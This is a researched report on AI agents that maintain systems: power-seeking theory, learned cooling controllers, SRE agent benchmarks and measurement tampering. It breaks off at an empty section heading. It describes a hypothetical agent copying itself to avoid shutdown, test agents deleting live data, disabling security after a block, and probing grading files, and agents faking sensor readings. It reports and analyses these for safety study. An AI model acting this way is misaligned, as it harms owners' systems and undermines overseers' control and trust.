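In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems don't support the conclusion people most often draw from them, that AI agents are likely to disempower humanity. Even if power is useful for many goals, agents may not pursue it, and those that do may not pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

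Thorstad also objects to what the theorems count. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states, in which the agent might do things like count sheep, that it can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward assignments favor entering it. If real agents would enter it, designers could neutralize them by offering them Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that these states are all much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behavior, and the original argument about shutdown loses its force too.

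His other main objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would describe a robber, and listing more crimes would create more rearrangements that favor crime, but neither makes this person more likely to commit one. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad also argues that the theorems assume almost nothing about an agent's designers, who may be able to steer its rewards away from catastrophe.

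These criticisms are good reasons not to treat the theorems as a forecast, and Turner and colleagues had already conceded part of the point about designers. But an agent can cause trouble without seeking world domination. A shop's owner would object to an agent that secretly copied itself to a second server to keep maintaining the checkout. The agent might do so because the goal "keep the checkout available" directly creates the incentive, and seeing this requires no theorem about most goals.

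Thorstad's evidence that language models would recognize such limits is also thin. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A sensible answer to a hypothetical question is only weak evidence of what an agent will do when someone interrupts its work.

### Do target ranges lower the stakes?

Pihlakas argues that homeostatic goals should also make agents safer, because an agent can rest when all its variables are in range, and having several goals should keep it from going to extremes for any one of them.

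An older theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Thorstad also examines, helps show when this would work. In their model, an agent can move resources between regions of the world. If the most it could lose by changing a region is *c*, it will strip that region whenever using the resources elsewhere would gain it more than *c*. A revenue maximizer might eventually find such a gain, however large *c* is. But if an agent's main score can't exceed 1 and is already 0.9999, it can raise that score by at most 0.0001, so even a small concern for the region is enough to protect it.

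A target range gives this protection only while the agent is close to its target. With a squared penalty and a target of 100 mugs, moving from 99 mugs to 100 gains one point, but moving from zero to 100 gains 10,000. An agent that acts mildly on an ordinary day may therefore take extreme actions in a crisis. Capping the penalty would reduce the most the agent could gain. With a cap of 400 points, it would treat an empty stockroom as no worse than being 20 mugs short.

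An exact target also gives the agent an incentive to control whatever causes deviations from it. If unpredictable sales leave the stock about five mugs above or below target in a typical week, the expected penalty is about 25 points a week. The agent could avoid this penalty by restricting customers to fixed weekly orders. Removing the penalty when stock is within 10 mugs of the target would eliminate most of this incentive, because the stock would usually stay in that range anyway.

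Even a well-chosen range doesn't limit how long the goal lasts. An agent that must keep stock between 90 and 110 mugs forever still has a reason to avoid shutdown, so it needs the same assignment clause as one that looks after the checkout. Additional goals protect only what they cover. An agent with ranges for stock, cash and delivery times might still lock staff out of the stockroom to stop them borrowing mugs.

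## How do AI controllers run cooling plants and industrial processes?

Much of the public evidence on AI controllers running physical equipment comes from cooling. A cooling plant has to keep temperatures within a range, which is a homeostatic goal, and use as little energy as possible, which is a maximization goal. The temperature range limits how far a controller can cut energy use, since without it the controller would save the most energy by switching the plant off.

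### One five-minute cycle

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a controller that Google, its AI lab DeepMind and the building-systems company Trane tested at two commercial sites. It ran chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning. Such a plant normally follows fixed rules that engineers write in advance. The learned controller instead went through these steps every five minutes:

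1. It reads 50 measurements, such as water temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on.
2. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, including the temperature of the chilled water and the number of pumps to run. Every combination has to satisfy 59 rules about the settings themselves.
3. Ten neural networks predict what each combination would do over the next 15 minutes, both to energy use and to 24 quantities that have limits.
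4. It discards the combinations that would probably break a limit.
5. It picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use. About 5% of the time it tries a promising but less certain one, to collect new data.
6. The building's own management system checks the settings, changes them if necessary, and passes them to the equipment.

The ten networks start from different random values, and their predictions tend to differ where they have seen little data, so the controller leaves a wider safety margin when the predictions vary more. Suppose the water must not exceed 45°F. If the networks predict 44.5°F on average with a standard deviation of 0.7, the controller adds the two to get 45.2 and rejects the combination. An average prediction of 44°F with the same standard deviation would pass.

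The plant returned to its ordinary rules if the controller broke a limit by more than an agreed tolerance, or if no combination passed the filters. Staff could also switch the controller off whenever its choices worried them, and someone at Trane then had to flip a switch before it could resume.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a similar arrangement in Google's data centers. The AI runs in the cloud, and a control system on site checks each instruction against limits of its own. Any return to the plant's ordinary rules is smooth, because a sudden change of settings could itself cause trouble.

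### Weighing temperature against energy

Luo and colleagues' controller applies the limits first and then minimizes energy use. They chose this order partly because they found it very hard to get anyone to quantify how bad it would be to break a limit.

The alternative is to put both parts of the goal into one cost. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, did this on a Google server floor, where fans and water valves regulate the air around the servers. For one fan and one temperature, the cost at each moment is

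q(temperature − target)² + r(fan speed − minimum)²

where *q* and *r* are weights. The full version has similar terms for air pressure and water use. The controller predicts the total cost of a sequence of settings and finds the cheapest sequence. It then carries out only the first step and recalculates 30 seconds later, so a wrong prediction doesn't commit it for long.

A weighted cost lets the controller give up a little accuracy to save energy. Suppose the air would be 2°C above target with the fan at its minimum, and every 10 points of fan speed cools it by 1°C. With *q* = 100 and *r* = 0.1, raising the fan speed by 20 points hits the target exactly and gives a weighted cost of 40. Raising it by only 18 points leaves the air 0.2°C too warm but reduces the weighted cost to about 36.

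Briefly exceeding a limit can be harmless on a server floor, but many industrial limits must hold at all times. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes limits that hold on average from limits that hold at every step. A tank that averages 60°C over a day may still have spent ten minutes at 120°C. Process plants typically need limits to hold at every step, both while the controller is learning and afterwards. Most methods for learning under constraints only meet limits on average, and only after training is over.

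### Results from 2016 to 2022

Google's first system only recommended settings, and people applied them. Evans and Gao (2016) reported in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that it cut the energy used for cooling by 40% in a live data center. It also cut overhead, the energy a building uses beyond what its computers need, by 15%. The cut in the building's total energy use is much smaller. For example, if overhead adds 20% to the computers' energy use, cutting it by 15% lowers the total by 2.5%. The published evidence is a graph of one typical day, on which overhead falls when the recommendations start and rises when they stop.

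The data center's staff told Google that following the AI system's recommendations took too much effort, so Google later let the system set the controls itself. In August 2018, Gamble and Gao reported that energy savings had grown from 12% at the launch of direct control to about 30% nine months later, as the system gathered data. They measured energy per unit of cooling, which accounts for changes in the building's cooling needs. But they compared the results with the site's own past, so other changes there could have caused some of the gain.

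Lazic and colleagues compared one day of their controller with a week of ordinary control, using only periods when temperature and pressure were close to target. Their controller cost 6% less to run with the same type of temperature target, and about 9% less when it directly regulated the air in front of the servers. The ordinary controllers were cheaper when the incoming water was cool and the servers weren't busy. Lazic and colleagues call the 9% a potential saving that needs longer tests.

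Luo and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of the four. At each site, the learned controller and the ordinary rules alternated daily for three months. The researchers left out the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, even though engineers had tuned the ordinary rules beforehand. It saved less in hot weather and at high demand, probably because equipment near full capacity leaves the controller few choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this as good evidence from two field experiments, but not as a broad, lasting rollout.

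### Deployment in 2025 and 2026

Those results have not led to widespread use in heavy industry. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) calls real-world deployment rare, particularly in chemical processing and power generation. *DEPLOY-RL* (November 2026) still finds that learned controllers rarely reach production where safety is critical. It adds that an operator might hesitate because wrongly approving a controller can cause a safety violation, while wrongly rejecting one only forgoes some efficiency.

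In power and process plants, machine learning seems to be used more often for prediction than for control. The examples in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), include detecting early signs of equipment faults and predicting the frequency of a power grid. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

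Data centers are further along. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% that Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 from a learned controller in a working data center. But even here, much of the evidence comes from simulation, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) criticizes researchers for rarely connecting the accuracy of their predictions to actual energy savings.

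*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from Nanyang Technological University and the cloud operator Alibaba, reports a saving of 4.09% with the air entering the servers always between 18 and 27°C. Zhang and colleagues measured this in a digital twin, a simulation adjusted to match a real data center. The twin's average error in predicting the cooling plant's total power was 1.86%, which is large next to a 4.09% saving, though some of the error would affect both controllers equally. The paper also cites an industry survey in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

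A test in Germany shows how much a simulated result can change on real equipment. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, analyze a learned controller that ran a research factory's heating network, including a boiler, two engines that produce both heat and electricity, and a heat store. The simulation covered 90 days, and the real test covered three.

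| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Real: rules | Real: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

In simulation, the learned controller outperformed the rule-based one on all four measures. In the factory, it did better only on emissions, which were slightly lower. It cost more to run, wasted more energy and left the water colder. The test lasted only three days and the two controllers started from different conditions, but the temperature shortfall is hard to dismiss. The simulation had matched the factory's measured energy use to within about 6% over two days, but that evidently wasn't accurate enough to predict how the controller would perform there.

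The factory also had a fallback. If the middle of a buffer tank went below 45°C or above 85°C during production, the ordinary rules took over until the temperature recovered. The target was 70°C, so water a few degrees too cool would never have triggered the fallback. This kind of fallback prevents dangerous temperatures, but the operator needs a separate measure of how well the controller works.

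### Why mistakes usually stay small

The controller in Luo and colleagues' trials had an open-ended instruction to save energy, but it could only adjust 12 settings within fixed ranges, such as 40 to 52°F for a chiller. It could not use these settings to obtain money, start another program or affect its own off switch. It also planned only 15 minutes ahead, so it had no reason to take the long-term precautions that make an unlimited maintenance goal worrying.

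These few settings are enough because many disturbances need the same response. For example, a hot afternoon and a crowded shopping center both require more cooling. This reduces the requisite variety, the range of different responses the controller needs.

Engineers also understand the equipment well enough to test a model before it controls anything. At one site, running two chillers used more power than running one when demand was low, and less when demand was high. Luo and colleagues collected a few dozen such relationships and checked whether the networks' predictions reflected them. They used a hand-written rule to decide how many chillers to run. A chiller wasn't supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so this decision required planning much further ahead than the others did.

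Large volumes of water and air change temperature slowly, so a controller that takes new readings every few minutes can usually correct a poor choice before it does harm. The plant also already has a working controller, so if the AI hands control back to it, cooling continues, though somewhat less efficiently.

Google accepted smaller savings in exchange for these protections when it kept its system within a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed.

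### Where learned controllers fail

A model can learn surprisingly little from years of normal operation. Fixed rules respond to the same conditions in the same way, so the logs don't show what a different setting would have done. Luo and colleagues' early networks learned to predict energy use without using the settings, relying only on the other measurements, so their predictions were accurate on the old data but useless for choosing a setting. The researchers eventually trained only on data from days when the learned controller was running, though the ordinary rules had produced about ten times as much.

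Lazic and colleagues found the same thing when they let their controller vary the fans and valves at random for three hours, within a safe range and with a cap on the size of each change. The controller ran the floor about 7% more cheaply with a model trained on those three hours than with one trained on a week of ordinary logs.

This remedy can't be used near the limits, because collecting data there could overheat the server floor. The predictions are therefore least tested where a mistake would do the most damage. Disagreement among the ten networks gives some warning that a prediction is unreliable, but networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction.

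Rare conditions cause a similar gap. Luo and colleagues' two trials each lasted three months, so neither covered a full year of weather. The equipment also changes. Chillers lose efficiency as dirt and mineral deposits build up. Cleaning restores it at once, which leaves a model trained the week before out of date.

Sensors drift too. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which saved energy and still delivered water at 45°F. This method stops working when a technician recalibrates the chiller's thermometer. It also relies on the thermometer in the pipe, and a false reading there could cause both the controller and the fallback to respond incorrectly.

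Some failures came from how people wrote the limits. Building managers could easily recognize an unacceptable situation but struggled to list them all in advance. Some of their rules conflicted, which left the controller with no permitted setting. Others were so tight that the ordinary controller broke them too. Luo and colleagues spent a lot of time working with Trane to relax and correct the rules, and a company installing such controllers in hundreds of buildings would have to repeat much of this work at each one.

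### What the 2025 guidance asks of operators

CISA published its guidance on December 3, 2025, together with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary and creates no legal requirements, though operators still have to meet any existing ones. It holds people responsible for physical safety whatever tools they use, and its main advice to them is to:

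- consider first whether established technology would do the job
- limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop
- set thresholds at which the plant reverts to ordinary automation or manual control
- keep up the skills needed to run the plant by hand
- check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration or voltage readings
- log the AI's decisions under an identity of its own

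The agencies also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they can invent plausible but false information.

Much of this matches what Google and Trane were already doing, but the advice about a human in the loop is harder to apply. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Google stopped having people carry out each decision because it was too much work for them, and a person who has approved hundreds of sensible settings is unlikely to check the next one closely.

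CISA allows a lighter arrangement, in which safety thresholds or readings from a second sensor determine when a person steps in. It also warns that problems with an AI in direct control can escalate before operators notice, and that false alarms distract them. In a cooling plant, it probably makes sense for the automatic fallback to act first and a person to investigate afterwards.

That leaves operators with little practice for times when the fallback also fails. Regular days under ordinary control, like those in Luo and colleagues' trials, would keep the old rules tested, but staff would still need separate drills in running the plant by hand.

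## Can language-model agents hold a steady target and keep services running?

The learned controllers in cooling plants rely on data from the equipment they run. A language-model agent can take on a maintenance goal from a few sentences of instructions, with no training on the system it will maintain. This makes the agent much easier to deploy, but its ability to hold a target has to come from its general training.

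### Holding a number near its target

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested this ability with the simple games in BioBlue. In the easiest one, the model has to keep one number close to a target. At each step, the number randomly rises or falls by a few units, and the model replies with an amount to add. It can't subtract, so when the number is too high, it has to add nothing and wait. Each run lasted 100 steps, with the full history in the prompt. Two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, played every game ten times.

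Both models mostly succeeded when the game had one number. Another game has two numbers, each with its own target of 100. The numbers don't affect each other, so this is like playing the easy one-number game twice at once. The models often played it well for a while and then began adding to one number without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini played correctly for about 40 steps, then pushed the second number to more than 220 above its target.

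In another run, the same model added 15 units at step 31, 20 at step 32 and 25 at step 33, and kept raising the amount by five with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was adding 325 units to a number that was already more than 10,000 too high. For that step, the model earned 325 points for the units added and lost more than 100,000 for the distance from the target.

In the game of splitting ten units between two totals, GPT-4o mini started one run by giving 5 to each. It then moved to 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and by the sixth step had reached 0 and 10, where it stayed until the end. The prompt included a hint that balance was beneficial, which improved results overall but didn't prevent failures like this one.

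In the last game, the model harvests a crop that regrows faster when more of it is left. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, which slowed the regrowth, while GPT-4o mini took too little. In one run, the crop stood at its maximum of 20 and GPT-4o mini repeated harvests of 2, 3 and 4, although it could have taken 5 every time without reducing the crop.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. One is that models increasingly copy the pattern of their own recent actions instead of following the instructions. This fits the published runs well, since 15, 20, 25 and 5–5, 4–6, 3–7 both look like number sequences the model continued. Another is that models fall back on maximization when they are uncertain. The prompts may have encouraged this, because they included the instruction to "optimise for the best rewards" in games where every unit added earned a point. The experiments can't distinguish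 between these explanations. A simple test of the first would be to run the games without the history, which a model doesn't need in order to play well.

*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) adds that models usually don't recover once they start to drift. But the published excerpts are chosen to illustrate failures, and BioBlue reports no failure rates. Newer models have replaced the two it tested, and its February 2026 revision adds no others. The results show that this kind of drift can happen, which is a reason to test for it, but they don't show how often a current agent would drift.

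Extra training and checking may help agents hold a steady target. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) describes a temperature controller built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small language model, with extra training for the task. One agent chooses each action, and another checks it and can ask for a different one. In a typical case, the controller started at 42°C with a target of 25°C and ran for 500 steps without overshooting. That is five times as long as a BioBlue run, but the controller had only one target, and BioBlue's models could also hold a single target without extra training.

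### One incident at a time

Keeping a real service running is harder than adding to a number, because the agent has to work out what went wrong before it can fix it. Companies employ site reliability engineers (SREs) to do this work. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on it with 90 practice incidents, each in a live application running on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across many machines. The agent can read logs and measurements and run commands. It first submits a diagnosis, which a language model grades against a nine-question checklist. It then submits a repair, which a program grades by checking whether the service has recovered.

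Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the best diagnosis rate, 72.6%. Stratus, an agent designed for this work, had the best repair rate, 78.5%, with the same model. Claude Code had the best rate of getting both right in one attempt, 60.7%. These figures come from runs without unrelated faults. When Clark and colleagues briefly introduced such faults, every agent's diagnoses got worse, because the agents tended to pursue the first anomaly they found.

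An agent can fix a service without knowing what was wrong with it. After a wrong diagnosis, repairs succeeded between 22% and 62% of the time, depending on the agent and the level of distraction. Sometimes the agent recognized a symptom and applied the usual remedy, and sometimes it kept trying until something worked. This is good enough for one incident, but an agent that keeps a service running long-term may also record its diagnosis and rely on it next time, so a wrong diagnosis can do harm even after a successful repair.

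Agents struggled more with 13 problems of kinds missing from earlier tests. Some involve failures that sustain themselves. In one, an application gives up on each internal request after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. Clark and colleagues put it under heavy load and then briefly slowed its processors. Requests timed out, the retries added load, and the extra load caused more timeouts even after the processors had recovered. No agent identified both interacting causes in any failure of this type.

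Claude Code correctly diagnosed and repaired 28% of these 13 problems, compared with 61% of the problems taken from earlier tests. Its result on the 13 rose to 49% when distractions were added. The 28% and 49% figures are imprecise because each is based on only 39 attempts.

For a maintenance goal, a repair also has to last. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks. The agents passed 91.5% of checks that the system worked, but only 80.9% of checks that the repair would survive events such as a restart. For example, an agent might correct a machine's network settings without saving them, so the next restart undoes the repair.

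The agents passed 38.9% of cleanup checks, such as closing the record of an incident. That figure comes from only two tasks, and each group of checks covers a different mix of tasks, so the declining pass rates from one group to the next are only roughly comparable. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, completed only 78% of its attempts perfectly.

### Sixty faults in an hour

SREGym and InfraBench give the agent a task and end when the task is done. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps an application running while new faults arrive. A run introduces about 60 faults over an hour, at a rate that rises fourfold, then continues for 30 minutes with no new ones. On average, about six faults are active at once, with a peak of 11.

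Nobody tells the agent when a fault begins. It runs every two minutes, for up to 110 seconds each time, with a list of all the alerts so far and any notes it has saved. Each fault lasts between four and twelve minutes before the test software removes it.

The score follows each fault through three stages:

score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × the average over all faults of (a + ab + abc)/3

Here *a* is 1 if the agent links the fault's alerts to a separate incident, *b* is 1 if it names the right service and the right faulty component, and *c* is 1 if it repairs the fault while the fault is still active. Otherwise each is 0. Because the terms multiply, the agent gets no credit for a repair unless it has also completed the earlier stages. If the agent attempts a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, *d* is 1, which halves the score.

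Suppose a run has four faults. The agent completes all three stages for one, only groups the alerts for another, and misses the other two. The agent earns 1, 1/3, 0 and 0 for the four faults, so its score is 33.3. An agent that grouped the alerts for all four faults and did nothing else would get the same score.

Tian and colleagues compared ten methods. One of them, Runbook, uses no AI. It looks up each alert in a fixed list and carries out the matching action once, such as undoing the latest release when errors rise or restarting a failed component. The other nine methods each ran with two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. For four of these nine, the table shows the better of the two models' results, averaged over three applications.

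| Method | Alerts grouped | Cause located | Repaired while active | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent (Kimi K2.5) | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook (no model) | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| ORBIT (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 76.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 25.9 |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 |

Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 was the only one of the 18 method-model combinations to beat Runbook. Keep-agent also relies partly on fixed rules, which group the alerts before the model looks for causes and proposes repairs. ORBIT, which Tian and colleagues designed to keep track of incidents between wake-ups, scored its 25.9 points without carrying out any repairs.

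Runbook had the highest repair rate in this comparison, at 2.4% of faults. Only Keep-agent completed all three stages for any fault, which it did three times in six runs. An agent with a score of 41.3 is therefore fairly good at noticing and explaining problems but almost never fixes them in time.

The effect on customers is harder to determine. Runbook's runs had 11% more slow or failed traffic than runs with no intervention. But ORBIT with Kimi K2.5 never intervened, and its runs had 7% less than the same baseline, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

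### Why so few repairs succeeded

Agents that acted usually chose the right service but the wrong remedy. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates reasoning with tool use, took 46 actions in its three runs with Kimi K2.5, and 44 of them targeted faults it never repaired. As faults accumulated, ReAct's reports rose from about 4 to 36 per wake-up, but it didn't act more often.

Agents also ran out of time. In one run, Claude Code identified the affected service, then tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a patch that the test's safety rules rejected. It then undid the faulty release, which was the correct repair, but only about two minutes before the fault was due to end, and the repair didn't take effect in time to count. Among the few repairs that did count, the fastest method had a median time of nearly seven minutes, and some faults lasted only four.

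Tian and colleagues also gave ReAct shorter runs with fewer faults, all of which stayed active until the run ended.

| Faults per run | Alerts grouped | Cause located | Repaired | All three stages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 | 72.8% | 28.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 0% | 25.4 |

ReAct repaired half the faults when there were five. As the number of faults rose, its score fell much less than its repair rate because it could still group alerts. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of load, because the shorter runs also used different schedules and wake-up intervals and, most importantly, gave the agent more time for each fault. With five faults, ReAct repaired more than it correctly located, which is consistent with SREGym's finding that agents can fix faults they haven't diagnosed. It may also reflect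 strict marking, which gives no credit for a correct diagnosis in unexpected words.

The choice of model also matters. Tian and colleagues chose the two models to keep costs down, and neither is among the most capable available. Kimi K2.5 still repaired about 40% of SREGym's incidents when it ran inside Stratus. It repaired a much smaller share in SRE-Marathon, probably partly because the faults overlapped and the deadlines were short, though the two benchmarks also used different agents and faults.

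A typical service has far fewer than sixty faults an hour, so the 2.4% figure is a poor predictor of how an agent would do in normal operation. The ranking of methods is also uncertain. ReAct scored 20.1, 17.0 and 7.3 on the same application under three fault schedules. All ten methods faced the same schedules in the main comparison, which makes it fairer, but other schedules might have produced a different ranking.

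### On-call agents at work

Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that has spent several months as first responder for the company's continuous integration systems, which build and test every change to its code. The agent works in a Slack channel with the engineers. Its standing instructions are text files that the team edits and reviews like code. They specify, for example, which alerts justify waking someone and which can wait until morning.

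The agent also keeps a memory file of every incident the team has resolved, with its cause and fix. It adds entries by itself and reads the file at the start of each investigation. When a pattern recurs often enough, the team moves it into the detailed instructions for that type of problem. After an engineer formed a theory from the configuration files before checking the measurements, the agent added an entry about checking the measurements first.

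In one incident, an engineer learned at 10 p.m. that about 44 tests had stopped running. The agent traced this to a feature flag (a switch that turns part of a program on or off) that someone had turned on that morning. It reported that turning the flag off would be safe, and a colleague did so. Three minutes later, the agent confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

In this setup, the agent typically investigates, a person makes the change, and the agent checks the result. Most often, the agent writes a code fix, which the on-call engineer reviews and releases. New features are an exception, because a separate agent can automatically expand or reduce their rollout as it monitors the first users' traffic.

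The on-call agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. In SRE-Marathon, every fault would normally have ended by then, so an agent can be useful at work and still do badly on that test. Anthropic doesn't report how often the first analysis is wrong, how often the agent leaves an urgent alert until morning, or whether incidents now end sooner. The article, which also promotes a product that Anthropic sells, is good evidence that engineers find the agent useful but weaker evidence that their systems are more reliable.

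Another Anthropic team has assigned an agent, which it calls a "superfan," to each component of its source-control system. *Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) quotes the team's description of these agents as acting like an experienced engineer with nothing to do but refresh charts and look for anything strange. The team says they notice subtle problems that its ordinary alerts miss, but it has kept those alerts as well.

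Congdon, a software engineer, built a prototype that watches new releases and configuration changes, since these cause many outages. An agent reads the service's code and writes a monitoring plan, ordinary software carries out the plan, and another agent investigates anything the software detects and can call in a person. Congdon found that this produced clearer signals at much lower cost than having an agent do all the watching, but gives no figures. The design resembles Keep-agent's, in which fixed software does the repetitive part and the model handles what needs judgment. It should also reduce the risk of the kind of drift seen in BioBlue, because a program that compares a number with a limit works the same way every time.

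Other operators seem similarly cautious about letting agents make changes. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 systems that use language models to help run online services, described in research published up to August 2026. Fourteen only give advice, and six can investigate but can't change anything. The other two can make changes within strict limits, but neither has been tested in a controlled comparison in a working service that measured recovery and side effects. Companies may also run agents that they haven't described in research papers.

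### When the agent does the damage

An agent with permission to repair a service can also break it. Clark and colleagues cite a March 2026 Business Insider report that Amazon tightened its controls on code after outages, one of which was caused by AI. They use it as an example of faulty AI-written code reaching a live service. An operations agent damaging a system it was supposed to maintain is a different failure. Testing before release can catch faulty code, but an operations agent often changes a system that is already live, so the remedies differ.

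InfraBench shows how such damage can happen, though only in test systems. One agent deleted live data from Cassandra, a database that keeps copies on several machines. Another wiped a machine to force it to rejoin its group after a network fault. A third, blocked by a single security rule, switched off the whole security system on a group of seven machines. Gao and colleagues flagged only 27 of 16,511 recorded commands as risky, and 22 of those were attempts to inspect the test's own grading files. Their review was incomplete, so the true number of risky commands could be higher.

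In SRE-Marathon, no agent attempted a forbidden operation, but agents did interfere with services unrelated to the incident they were working on. When ReAct ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, about 35% of its actions interfered with such services. Tian and colleagues had a separate program check every change against a list of permitted targets and actions. This protected the test system itself, but it couldn't screen out permitted changes that weren't sensible.

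Human approval of repairs would catch some of these mistakes, but an agent can also do damage while it investigates. In one InfraBench task, the agent has to recover a database from a log of recent changes. Opening the database can discard that log, so the agent has to copy the log first. Thirteen of the 18 combinations of agent and model made a destructive mistake of this kind in at least one attempt. Requiring a person to approve each repair wouldn't have prevented these mistakes if the agent could inspect anything without approval.

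## What goes wrong when the goal is a sensor reading?

In SREGym, a separate program checked whether the agent had repaired the service. But an owner who delegates a service for months usually has only a dashboard of readings, and the agent that maintains the service can often change the dashboard too. The agent can then keep the readings good either by keeping the service running or by changing what the dashboard shows.

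*Measurement tampering* is making a measurement look good without bringing about the state it should indicate. Suppose an agent has to keep an office at 20°C and judges its success by one wall thermometer. If the thermometer has drifted and shows 20 when the air is at 17, the reading is wrong. If the thermometer is accurate but hangs in a warm corner while people work beside a cold window, the reading is a poor proxy for their comfort. Neither case is tampering, but the agent would be tampering if it left a lamp on next to the thermometer, raising the reading to 20 while the office stayed cold.

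Monitoring of the shop's checkout can fail in the same three ways. A bug in the monitoring program can hide an outage, a test that only loads the page misses failed payments, and an agent can keep the status at "healthy" by silencing the alerts. Falsifying data to meet a performance target is also tampering.

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. It applies to both the badly placed thermometer and the lamp, but the two problems need different remedies. The owner can correct the bad placement by moving the thermometer to the window, but the agent can then move the lamp there too.

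An agent can tamper without intending to deceive. For example, it might silence an alert because that is the quickest way to clear a list of alerts. Silencing an alert can also be legitimate, such as when it is a false alarm and the agent reports what it did.

### Why maintenance goals are especially exposed

The owner checks the March report once, but a monitor that tests the checkout every minute takes 43,200 readings in 30 days. A single change to the monitor can make every later reading good, whether or not the checkout works. An AI that maintains the checkout honestly has to repair each new fault, so tampering once saves it more work the longer the job lasts.

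People also investigate bad readings but rarely check good ones. If a bad reading comes from a faulty sensor, they fix the sensor. Over time, the errors that remain are the ones that make things look better than they are, even if nobody has tampered with anything.

Damage can build up while a false reading hides it. If a shop's backup program records a success every night but saves empty files, the potential loss grows by a day's orders each day, and the owner may find out only when a disk fails. A false reading can also cause damage directly, because controllers act on it. If a lamp warms the thermometer to 20°C, the thermostat keeps the radiators off, and the pipes may freeze.

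### The formal problem

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases in which an AI manipulates several measurements at once. In its setup, *x* describes the agent's actions and the situation, and *y* is 1 if the outcome people care about happened and 0 if it didn't. The measurements m₁ to mₖ are also 1 or 0. Nobody can observe *y* directly in the hard cases, so training has to reward the measurements, for example by giving the agent a point when all of them are 1.

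When all the measurements are 1, the case is a *real positive* if *y* is also 1 and a *fake positive* if *y* is 0. The agent earns the same reward for both.

Suppose an agent can restore the checkout 80% of the time, or falsify any one reading 90% of the time. With one reading, tampering earns 0.9 points on average and repair earns 0.8, so training favors tampering. If the agent has to falsify three readings separately, it succeeds only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time, so training favors repair. But if one change, such as an edit to the page that displays the readings, falsifies all three, tampering earns 0.9 again and training favors it despite the extra sensors.

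Separate sensors also leave evidence when tampering fails. In this example, about 27% of attempts would fool some of the sensors but not all, so the owner would see contradictory readings.

### The 2023 benchmarks

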